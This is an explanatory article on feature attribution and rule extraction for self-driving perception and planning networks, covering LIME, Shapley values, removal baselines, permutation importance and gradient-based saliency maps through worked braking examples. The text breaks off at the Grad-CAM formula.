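# Feature attribution and rule extraction for explaining self-driving perception and planning models

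## Driving models and what it means to explain one

A self-driving car turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) into steering, acceleration and braking. Neural networks do much of this processing, including finding the objects around the car, forecasting how other road users will move and choosing a path. Engineers train these networks on examples instead of writing their rules by hand, which produces a very large set of numerical parameters that nobody can read as a list of reasons. If the car brakes on a clear street, a log can show each network's output at that moment but not why the network produced it.

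Two families of methods try to explain why a driving model produced a particular output. Feature attribution gives each feature of the input (a pixel, a lidar point, a road user, a variable such as speed) a score for its contribution to that output. Rule extraction builds if-then rules or a decision tree that reproduce a trained network's decisions. Both belong to the field of explainable AI. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) surveys 84 publications on the field's application to driving.

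### From sensors to a path

For more than two decades, developers mostly built the software as a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical order. Localisation matches sensor readings against a map to estimate the car's position and heading. Perception detects and classifies objects, picks out the drivable surface, and estimates the positions and speeds of everything nearby. Prediction forecasts the paths of other road users over the next several seconds. Planning uses those forecasts to choose the car's path, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Kuznietsov and colleagues divide planning further into choosing a route, choosing a manoeuvre along it, and finding a collision-free path that carries out the manoeuvre.

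Suppose a car brakes because a cyclist ahead will soon have to swing out around a van parked at the kerb. Several models with different inputs and outputs may be involved in that one action. The probabilities in the table are made up.

| Model | Takes in | Returns | On this street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Camera images, lidar points or both | Boxes around objects, each with a class and a confidence score | One box labelled "cyclist", one labelled "van" |
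| Trajectory predictor | Past positions of road users, usually with a map | Several possible paths for each road user, each with a probability | The cyclist swings out (0.7) or stops behind the van (0.3) |
| Planner | Objects, predicted paths, map and route | One path for the car, with its timing | A path that slows behind the cyclist |
| End-to-end model | Sensor data, the car's own state, a navigation command | One path, or steering and acceleration directly | A slowing path, with or without any boxes |

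An end-to-end model replaces several steps of the chain with one network that developers train as a whole. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that takes camera images, a navigation command and the vehicle's own state, and returns a future trajectory. Control often stays outside the network. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to ALVINN and NVIDIA's DAVE-2, single networks that output control commands directly and performed poorly in rare situations. Later systems such as UniAD kept perception, prediction and planning as recognisable parts but trained them towards a shared objective, and the newest ones use techniques from language models and image generators. End-to-end models are now also in commercial use. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full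 Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced everything from camera input to actuation with one network and removed thousands of lines of hand-written rules.

How well a driving model can be explained depends heavily on how much of its intermediate output is available. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) separates action-only models, which go straight from sensor data to actions, from perception-action models, whose training also includes perception tasks. With a perception-action model, an engineer can at least check whether the network detected a cyclist. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe the choice between modular and end-to-end systems as a trade-off. A modular system makes the origin of an error easy to find, but errors in early modules accumulate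 in later ones. Even the advantage of modules is limited, because a box labelled "cyclist" records what the detector returned but not why, and the detector is itself a neural network that needs explaining.

Developers usually train a driving model first by imitation learning, which adjusts the network's parameters until its output is close to what a human driver did in the same recorded situation. Many then refine the model by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives a numerical reward for qualities such as safety, comfort and progress. Either route produces a driving policy, a function from the observed state to a driving action. The imitation objective measures only the distance between the network's output and the driver's. If the recorded drivers usually slowed down beside parked vans, a network can score well by braking for vans, without using any information about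 cyclists.

### One question that is really several

"Why did the car brake?" can have several answers, depending on which output is being explained. In a modular car, the question could be why the detector reported a cyclist, why the trajectory predictor gave a 0.7 probability that the cyclist would swing out, or why the planner slowed the car given that forecast. Each question requires a separate computation on a separate model, and a good answer to one may not answer the others. In an end-to-end model, the final path may be the only output available to explain.

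An engineer must also choose the features used to explain the braking, which can be pixels, whole road users, or state variables such as the gap to the cyclist and the closing speed. This choice limits what an explanation can reveal. A method that assigns scores only to road users cannot assign one to a patch of glare on the lens or to the colour of the tarmac, even if the glare caused a false detection.

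An explanation also depends on the alternative the questioner has in mind. The psychologist Denis Hilton held that every why-question implicitly asks why one thing happened rather than another. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) applies his point to vehicles, so that asking why a car took one road means asking why it took that road instead of another. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, uses the word "foil" for the outcome that the questioner expected instead. In its example, a woman opens a door because she is hot. That is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to open the door or turn on the air conditioning.

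The street with the van works the same way. The cyclist explains why the car braked rather than kept its speed, but not why it braked rather than steered wide, since the cyclist is a reason for either manoeuvre. An oncoming car in the other lane may explain that choice. If the question is why the car braked so late, the answer may be that a parked vehicle had hidden the cyclist from the camera.

Attribution methods make their own comparison by replacing a feature with a baseline that represents its absence, such as grey pixels or a deleted vehicle. A baseline changes the input, whereas a foil is a different output, and a usable explanation has to specify both. Deleting a moving cyclist tests the effect of the cyclist's presence, but substituting a stationary cyclist tests the effect of the motion and can give a quite different score.

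### Kinds of explanation

A post-hoc explanation comes from a method applied to a trained model without changing it. Saliency maps, which show feature attributions as a heat map over an image or a point cloud, are a familiar example. A built-in explanation is part of the model's design. Examples include a decision tree that chooses the manoeuvre and the interpretable cost maps that Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, list among the remedies for opaque end-to-end systems. Atakishiyev and colleagues, in their taxonomy of visual explanations for end-to-end driving, also include a post-hoc category for translating a whole black-box network into a more interpretable model, which is close to the aim of rule extraction, but they found no study that fit it.

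Kuznietsov and colleagues regard built-in explanations as generally more trustworthy, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. Their paper is about language processing, but the argument does not depend on language. They give the example of attention weights, numbers inside many networks that set how strongly each part of the input feeds into the next layer. Researchers first took these weights as a ready-made explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that reading.

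Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one input, such as the scene at the moment the car brakes. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour on all inputs, and a cohort explanation covers a group of inputs, such as all brakings near parked vehicles. Feature attributions are mostly local. A surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate a complex one, can be local or global.

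Explanation methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A model-agnostic method alters the input, runs the model again and records what changes, so it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. A model-specific method uses the internals, such as the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each input value. This distinction is separate from the post-hoc one, since a gradient-based saliency map is post-hoc but still uses the network's internals. Writers often confuse the two, and Kuznietsov and colleagues remark that post-hoc methods usually have access only to the system and its inputs and outputs. An outside investigator without the manufacturer's parameters can use only model-agnostic methods, and even these require a running copy of the model, because a log of past inputs and outputs does not show what the model would have done on an altered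 scene.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the car's network is the one that brakes for parked vans, and it brakes on a street with both a van and a cyclist. The network did not use the cyclist, but a saliency map for the moment of braking highlights the cyclist. The map reassures the safety driver, because a careful human driver would have braked for the cyclist. But the car may not slow down on the next street, where there is a cyclist and no van.

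Jacovi and Goldberg give the standard terms for what went wrong. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. The map over the cyclist is plausible but unfaithful. A map that highlighted the van's rear corner would look wrong to most people, but it would be faithful, and far more useful to the engineers because it would expose the fault.

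People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human labels do not help either, because an explanation has to work for wrong outputs as well as right ones. A study that scores a saliency map by its overlap with a hand-drawn box around a cyclist therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. To show this, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust the punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlighting does not reflect how the model works.

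What can researchers measure instead? Jacovi and Goldberg sort the existing tests by the assumption that each one rests on:

- Two models give the same outputs if and only if they reason in the same way. This underlies the use of fidelity, the agreement between a surrogate's outputs and those of the model it imitates, as evidence of faithfulness.
- On similar inputs, a model gives similar outputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Tests of stability rely on this: an explanation should stay the same when nothing relevant to the output has changed.
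- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Erasure tests rely on this: delete the parts with the highest scores, and the output should change.

None of these holds strictly, and problems arise even in the example of the street with the van. Suppose that vans and cyclists only appear together in the recorded scenes. A surrogate with the rule "brake if there is a cyclist" then agrees perfectly on those scenes with a network that brakes only for vans, so it has perfect fidelity but gives the wrong reason for braking. Independence fails even for a well-behaved planner. Suppose the planner brakes at 3 m/s² when van and cyclist are both present, because the cyclist has to swing out, and does not brake when either is missing. Deleting either object lowers the braking by 3 m/s², so the two effects add up to 6 m/s², twice the braking to be explained.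 Any method that gives each object a single score has to divide the joint effect somehow, and Shapley values are one rule for doing so.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something. They argue that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. That standard seems right for driving, where a method could explain detections of nearby cars faithfully but detections of distant cyclists poorly. However, there is still no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, says that researchers still assess faithfulness only through proxies, and that their conclusions can vary from one task or model to another.

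### Recorded drives and live ones

Researchers test driving models, and explanations of them, in open loop or closed loop. In open-loop testing, the model receives recorded sensor data, and researchers compare its output with what happened on the recorded drive. The model's output does not affect its next input. In closed-loop testing, the model controls a car, usually a simulated one, and each action changes the next input. Some tests combine the two. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a simulator generates the test car's observations, while the other road users replay their recorded paths and do not react to it.

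Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeatable, but they miss much of what makes driving hard. Yang and colleagues describe how a slight deviation from the lane centre can accumulate until the car leaves the drivable area, a failure that cannot develop if every input comes from a recording. They also note that two trajectories can lie equally far from the human driver's path while one is smooth and the other full of hard braking. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) warned that good open-loop scores need not mean good driving, citing an experiment by Codevilla and colleagues that compared open-loop scores with driving scores across 45 models.

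This research often uses two collections of recorded drives. nuScenes contains camera, lidar and radar data from drives in the United States and Singapore, with labelled boxes around objects, so it suits work on detectors. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains road maps and the tracked movements of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and researchers use it mainly to train and score trajectory predictors.

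The test setting limits what an explanation can establish. If an engineer deletes the cyclist from one recorded frame and the planned path no longer slows, the cyclist affected that output at that instant. Finding out whether the car would have passed safely requires a closed-loop test. In a closed loop, however, the input at the moment of braking depends partly on the car's earlier actions. It may have moved towards the kerb three seconds earlier and so lost sight of the road beyond the van. An attribution over the current frame does not include that earlier decision.

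### Who wants explanations

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) divides the audience for explanations into three groups: end-users, technical staff, and regulators and insurers. These groups have competing needs.

Developers want to find faults. They have the model, the data and plenty of time, and they can tolerate a messy explanation if it is faithful. An engineer who learns that the model's braking depends on vans can collect recordings of cyclists on empty streets and retrain the model.

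After a failure, investigators need an account of one particular event. Omeiza and colleagues cite the International Telecommunication Union's "Molly problem", in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, and nobody sees it happen. Only the car's records can show what it detected and which rules and signs it acted on. The US National Transportation Safety Board has called for better event recording in automated vehicles for this reason. A plausible but unfaithful account could put the blame on the wrong component or company.

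A safety driver, or the owner of a car with supervised self-driving, has the least time for an explanation. Nebot and Berrio Perez say the job involves watching the road, understanding what the car is doing and being ready to take over instantly. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, a takeover usually lasts a few seconds in total. Reading an explanation on a screen takes the driver's eyes off the road, and the driver has no way to check it.

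Safety engineers and regulators need arguments about the whole system. ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a function works as built but is not good enough, calls for quantitative acceptance criteria for each hazard. As of a 2024 review by Kuznietsov and colleagues, no standard specified such criteria for AI-based functions. An explanation could support a claim like "the planner responds to cyclists", but that claim covers every street the car may meet. Even a faithful heat map of one braking event beside one van is only a single data point in its favour.

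## Measuring importance by removing inputs: LIME and Shapley values

If a planner brakes at 5 m/s² with a cyclist in the scene and at 2 m/s² after an engineer deletes the cyclist, the difference of 3 m/s² is one measure of the cyclist's importance. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods use this idea, and links it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in a single circumstance. The 26 methods differ in how they remove a feature, which quantity they measure afterwards, and how they condense the results into a score for each feature.

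The change in output after removing a feature is undefined until the engineer chooses what replaces the feature and which other features are present. Different choices can give completely different answers.

### What stands in for a missing feature

Most networks need a value for every input, so an engineer must replace an input rather than leave it out. The obvious replacement, zero, is often a bad one in driving. A following distance of zero means the bumpers are touching. If the planner receives positions relative to the car, a cyclist at position (0, 0) is inside the car. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes more generally that an all-zeros baseline can produce counterintuitive scores because the meaning of zero is arbitrary.

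Using the average value as the baseline can also mislead. Suppose a planner brakes at 4 m/s² whenever the gap to the car ahead is under 30 m, and the recorded drives contain gaps of 10 m and 60 m equally often. The average gap is 35 m, at which the planner does not brake. Running the planner on both recorded gaps and averaging the outputs gives 2 m/s² instead. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) argues for the second procedure, computing scores against many recorded baselines and then averaging them. The two procedures agree for linear models but can differ for driving networks, which are nonlinear.

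In images, a removed region can be filled with blur or content from an image generator instead of grey pixels. Deletion is easier for a planner that takes a list of objects, because such lists already vary in length. But deleting a lead car leaves the other traffic where it was, including any vehicle that had slowed down because of that car.

### Two road users, one braking manoeuvre

The definition also doesn't specify which other road users are in the scene when one is removed. Let v(S) be the braking strength a planner returns when only the road users in the set S are present. Suppose the scene has a lead car L and a cyclist C, with v(none) = 0, v(L) = 2, v(C) = 1 and v(both) = 5, all in m/s². The braking for both together exceeds the sum of the braking for each alone, perhaps because the lead car blocks the lane and the cyclist blocks the way around it.

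Deleting the lead car from the full scene lowers the braking from 5 to 1 m/s², so its importance is 4. Deleting the cyclist lowers it from 5 to 2, so the cyclist's importance is 3. These scores add up to 7, although the self-driving car braked at only 5. An engineer could instead add each road user alone to an empty road, which gives 2 for the lead car and 1 for the cyclist, a total of 3. The totals differ from 5 because 2 m/s² of the braking occurs only when both road users are present, and removal counts this amount twice while addition leaves it out.

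Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing such joint effects in 1953, for games in which players earn something together. His method adds the players one at a time, records how much each one changes the total, and averages over all possible orders. With two road users there are two orders:

- If the lead car comes first, it adds 2 and the cyclist then adds 3.
- If the cyclist comes first, it adds 1 and the lead car then adds 4.

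The averages are 3 for the lead car and 2 for the cyclist, which add up to 5. For a set N of n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change from adding i to the set S. The fraction in front is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

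The case for this formula is that no other one satisfies four axioms together:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(N) − v(none), here 5 m/s².
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same change to every set get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if v is the sum of two functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

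Lundberg and Lee (2017) derive the same formula from a slightly different set of properties in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. One is consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present.

A second planner brakes at 5 m/s² for the lead car alone, the cyclist alone, or both. When both are present, deleting either one doesn't change the braking, so each gets a removal score of 0. In either order, the first one added contributes 5 and the second contributes 0, so each gets an average contribution, or Shapley value, of 2.5.

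| Score | First planner (L, C) | Second planner (L, C) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the full scene | 4, 3 | 0, 0 | How much less would the car have braked here without this road user? |
| Addition to an empty road | 2, 1 | 5, 5 | How hard would the car brake for this road user alone? |
| Shapley value | 3, 2 | 2.5, 2.5 | What is this road user's share of the braking, if shares must add up and every order counts equally? |

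An investigator who wants to know whether the car would have braked even if its detector had missed the cyclist needs the removal score. For the second planner, zero is the right answer. An engineer who concluded from the two zeros that the planner ignores both road users would be wrong, and could find the mistake by deleting both at once. The Shapley values would not lead to that mistake, but nobody could observe an effect of 2.5 m/s², because deleting a road user from any of these scenes changes the braking by either 5 m/s² or nothing.

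Averaging can also hide a fault. A third planner might brake at 5 for the lead car alone and at 2 for the cyclist alone, but only at 3 when both are present. The cyclist adds 2 on an empty road and subtracts 2 when the lead car is there, so its Shapley value is zero, even though its presence weakens the response to the lead car. A safety engineer would want to find that fault. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be zero for features that are relevant to a prediction and non-zero for irrelevant ones. The values of v for the individual scenes contain the information that the average loses, and with two road users an engineer can read all four.

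### LIME: fitting a line around one scene

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) condenses the same kind of data by fitting a simple model to it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which explains one output at a time:

1. Split the input into components that a person can recognise, such as patches of an image, and describe each altered input by a list of ones (present) and zeros (absent).
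2. Remove random groups of components, using grey for absent image patches, and run the model on each altered input.
3. Give each altered input a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, with at most K non-zero coefficients. These coefficients are the scores.

Formally, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

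Here f is the original model, x the input to explain, z an altered input and z′ its list of ones and zeros. The weight π is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from x to z and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. The term Ω rules out models with more than K coefficients. Finding the best K features exactly takes too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select K features with Lasso, a regression method that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of those features by ordinary least squares.

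For the first planner, LIME's scores depend on how the scenes are weighted. If all four scenes count equally, the fitted line is −0.5 + 3L + 2C, where L and C are 1 if the road user is present and 0 otherwise. With two features, equal weights happen to give the Shapley values. If the weight halves with each road user removed, the scores become about 3.3 and 2.3. As the weighting concentrates further on scenes close to the original, they approach the removal scores of 4 and 3. Covert and colleagues prove that, in general, LIME can return removal scores, Shapley values or other quantities depending on the weights. Two engineers who choose different weights could therefore both report "LIME scores" for the same braking but measure different quantities.

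A line cannot represent a joint effect. With equal weights, LIME's prediction is off by 0.5 m/s² in every scene for the first planner and by 1.25 m/s² for the second, where it predicts braking of 6.25 m/s² for a scene in which the planner brakes at 5. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest measuring the fit on the altered inputs and showing the result to the user, who otherwise can't tell from a score that the line fits badly. They also describe a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". No set of image patches can explain that label, because it depends on the tint of the whole picture.

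LIME can still expose faults that are not apparent from accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a text classifier that separated messages about atheism from those about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation highlighted words from the message headers, such as "Posting". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A planner that brakes for parked vans because cyclists usually ride near them has the same sort of fault.

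When the method appeared, explaining one prediction with 5,000 altered inputs took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes for Google's Inception image network. Because the method samples these inputs at random, two runs can also return somewhat different scores.

### Approximating Shapley values

An exact Shapley value needs v for every subset of the features, which means 2ⁿ evaluations for n features. Two road users require four evaluations, but 30 require about 1.07 billion, which would take about 124 days at 10 milliseconds each. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) notes that the exact computation is NP-hard in general, so a shortcut that works for every model is unlikely, and researchers approximate the values instead.

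Permutation sampling follows the definition directly. It draws some orders at random, adds the features in each order, and averages the changes. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) gives a bound on the number of orders T that suffices:

$$T\ge\frac{2r^2n}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

Here r is the range of v, ε is the largest acceptable combined error (the square root of the summed squared errors across all scores), and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding ε. For 30 road users, braking values between 0 and 5 m/s², ε = 0.5 m/s² and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 42,500 orders, or about 1.2 million runs. At 10 milliseconds each, these runs take about three and a half hours.

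This bound covers the worst case. If the road users do not interact, each one changes the output by the same amount in every order, so a single order gives the exact answer. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves a related result for outputs that are sums of separate terms, such as one for traffic ahead and another for a junction. A single order then gives the correct total for each group, although it may divide that total incorrectly within the group. Random orders also tend to repeat the same subsets, so *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) recommends storing each value of v instead of recomputing it.

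Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of ways to define and estimate Shapley values for models. Its model-agnostic version, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression but replaces the distance weights. A subset with s of the n features gets the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

With these weights, the coefficients of the fitted line are the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty set and for the full set, which forces the line to match the model in both cases. For the first planner, the scores must therefore add up to 5. The two remaining scenes have equal weight, so the regression gives the pair of scores that adds up to 5 and comes closest to the single-user outputs of 2 and 1, which is 3 and 2. With ten features, a subset containing one feature has 70 times the weight of a subset containing five.

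In practice, Kernel SHAP fits its linear model to a sample of the subsets. Lundberg and Lee report that it needs fewer model runs than permutation sampling for similar accuracy. For decision trees, the related TreeSHAP avoids the exponential running time by using the tree's structure.

### Speed and following distance

All these calculations assume that v is already defined, but its definition is disputed when inputs are correlated. Speed and gap are correlated because drivers leave longer gaps at higher speeds. Suppose half the recorded scenes show town driving at 10 m/s with a 10 m gap, and the other half show motorway driving at 30 m/s with a 60 m gap. Planner A brakes at 4 m/s² only when the gap is under 30 m, and its output does not depend on speed. Its average output is 2 m/s², so the attributions to speed and gap for the braking in town must add up to 4 − 2 = 2 m/s².

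Marginal removal replaces a missing feature with values from all the recordings, regardless of the known features. Conditional removal uses only values that occur together with the known features. For example, if the speed is 10 m/s, the gap is missing, and the recordings pair that speed only with 10 m gaps, conditional removal uses only 10 m, while marginal removal also uses the 60 m gaps recorded at other speeds.

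Conditional removal therefore gives credit to speed, which planner A never reads. Once the speed is known to be 10 m/s, the gap must be 10 m, and the expected braking rises from 2 to 4. Speed gets 2 if it comes first in the order and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. The gap also gets 1. Marginal removal gives 0 to speed and 2 to the gap. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an equivalent example, a function that ignores the second of its two inputs, which are always equal.

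Marginal removal has the opposite weakness, because it runs the planner at 30 m/s with a 10 m gap, a scene that never appears in the recordings. Planners B and C behave exactly like A on every recorded scene but differ in that one.

| | Planner A | Planner B | Planner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking at 10 m/s, 10 m gap (recorded) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Braking at 30 m/s, 60 m gap (recorded) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
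| Braking at 10 m/s, 60 m gap (not recorded) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Braking at 30 m/s, 10 m gap (not recorded) | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Marginal Shapley values (speed, gap) | 0, 2 | −1, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Conditional Shapley values (speed, gap) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The marginal score for speed ranges from −1 to 1 because of a scene that was in none of the planners' training data, so their outputs for it may be close to arbitrary. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) criticizes marginal removal for this reason, since splicing data points together means evaluating the model on highly unrealistic inputs. Aas, Jullum and Løland warn in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) that treating dependent features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

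Covert and colleagues defend conditional removal with an argument from probability. If a model trained on examples estimates an outcome from all its inputs, then by the laws of probability its estimate from only some of them must be the average output over the missing inputs, weighted by how likely those are given the known ones. This argument suits a trajectory predictor, whose output is a forecast. It is less compelling for a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning, because a braking command is a choice rather than an estimate.

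Janzing and colleagues analyze cause and effect inside the computer, so they distinguish a feature of the world, such as the true gap, from the number that enters the algorithm. Both may depend on other things in complicated ways, but the output depends only on the numbers. To measure the effect of one number, they argue, an engineer should set it without changing the distribution of the others, which is marginal removal. By this argument, Lundberg and Lee should have defined SHAP by marginal removal, which they used only as an approximation to conditional removal.

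Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, add evidence from a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The model uses only three of its ten features, yet conditional Shapley values gave credit to the other seven. They also found a problem with estimating the conditional distribution from exact matches in the data. If every value is unique, each feature alone identifies the scene, so all features get the same score. Speeds measured to several decimal places are nearly unique. Newer methods model the distribution instead, and a better estimate fixes this problem, but unused features can get credit even when the distribution is known exactly.

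In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right convention depends on the application, and they tested both. In the first test, a model predicted whether loan applicants would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset them to the average, one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because following the conditional ranking meant resetting some features that had little or no effect on the model. The second test used measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking recovered more of those 40 genes, because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

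The loan test is the closer match for the question of why a planner braked. A conditional score for speed is not evidence that the planner uses speed. More seriously, planners B and C have identical conditional scores in the table but would respond differently to another vehicle cutting in on a motorway. The gap can then be 10 m at 30 m/s, and B would brake hard while C would not brake at all. A scene missing from the recordings may be rare and dangerous but still possible, so an engineer has reason to test it. Other spliced scenes, such as a cyclist inside the body of the lead car, are impossible and should not affect a score. Marginal removal mixes the two kinds, and someone has to inspect the altered scenes to separate them.

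Inconsistent terminology makes published scores hard to compare. SHAP values for a planner are hard to interpret unless the study states how it removed features. Chen and colleagues call marginal removal "interventional" because it intervenes on the model's inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third convention that intervenes on the world instead, so raising the speed also lengthens the gap a driver would leave. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, whereas Covert and colleagues reported in 2020 that the SHAP software used marginal removal by default.

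### Explaining an output or explaining accuracy

The scores so far divide a model's output among its features, but a method can also attribute the model's accuracy to them. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, shuffles one feature's values among a set of recorded scenes. If the feature is the gap, for example, each scene gets another scene's gap, and the gap's importance is the resulting increase in the model's average error.

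An input's importance for the output and its importance for accuracy can have opposite signs. The first planner brakes at 5 m/s² for the lead car and the cyclist, and at 2 m/s² for the lead car alone. If 2 was the right response, deleting the cyclist lowers the braking by 3 and removes the whole error, so the cyclist increased the output but made it less accurate. If 5 was the right response, the same deletion creates an error of 3. The output scores are the same in both cases.

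Accuracy scores therefore need the true outcome. For a detector, this comes from human labels, and for a trajectory predictor, it is the path the other road user takes over the next few seconds. A planner has no single correct output, because several manoeuvres may be safe. Researchers who treat the recorded driver's action as the truth measure how much a feature helps the planner imitate that driver. After a crash, an investigator can explain the car's output without knowing what it should have done, but must decide what it should have done before attributing its error.

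Shuffling also creates unrecorded combinations of speed and following distance. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that in a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected importance of a feature is 2β²Σ(x − x̄)², where β is its coefficient and x̄ its average value. This formula has no term for how closely the feature tracks the others. Following distance can therefore score highly even if speed carries almost the same information and a model retrained without following distance would do nearly as well. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three alternatives that reduce or eliminate extrapolation to unrecorded combinations.

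Retraining without the feature avoids the unrealistic scenes, but it tests whether a planner needs following distance to do well, not whether the existing planner uses it. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) shows that the two answers can differ. On the same simulated data, classifiers with similarly low error depended on one feature to clearly different degrees. After retraining a planner on the same drives, engineers would therefore have to compute its importance scores again, even if its accuracy had not changed.

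## Saliency maps for camera and lidar networks

A 1,600 × 900 camera image has 1.44 million pixels, far too many to test by removing them one at a time. Some saliency methods instead use gradients, which score every pixel in a single calculation, while others hide large random patches of the image. Some networks also contain attention weights, which engineers can plot directly as a map. These heat maps can look alike even though they measure different things.

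### Gradients and guided backpropagation

Suppose a network looks at an image and returns a score for the class "cyclist". An engineer makes a plain gradient map in three steps:

1. Run the network forward on the image and choose the output to explain, here the cyclist score.
2. Work backwards from that score, layer by layer, computing how much a tiny change in each value would change it, until the calculation reaches the pixels.
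3. Combine the results for each pixel's red, green and blue values into one number and draw the numbers as a heat map.

This takes one forward and one backward pass, and it requires access to all the network's parameters.

Changing an input slightly can have a very different effect from removing it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. If x were the brightness of a bicycle reflector and f a detector's confidence, the gradient would give a very bright reflector no credit, because dimming it slightly would not change the confidence.

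Gradient maps also tend to be speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to several copies of the image and averaging their maps. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass instead. Many networks use units that output zero when their input is negative, and the ordinary gradient does not pass back through a unit whose output was zero. Guided backpropagation also discards negative values during the backward pass, so it keeps only signals that would raise the score. The resulting maps are sharper, but they no longer show the gradient of the network's output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the guided backpropagation maps for the two classes were nearly identical. Maps that are this similar across classes cannot explain why a network chose "cyclist" rather than "pedestrian".

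### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues developed Grad-CAM to produce maps that differ between classes. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers produce feature maps: grids of numbers that show where in the image a learned pattern occurs. The method has four steps:

1. Run the network forward and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen score with respect to every cell of those feature maps.
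3. Average the gradients over each feature map to get one weight per map.
4. Add up the feature maps with these weights, set negative totals to zero, and stretch the result to the size of the image.

In symbols, if $A^k$ is feature map k, Z its number of cells and y the score, the saliency map L is

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

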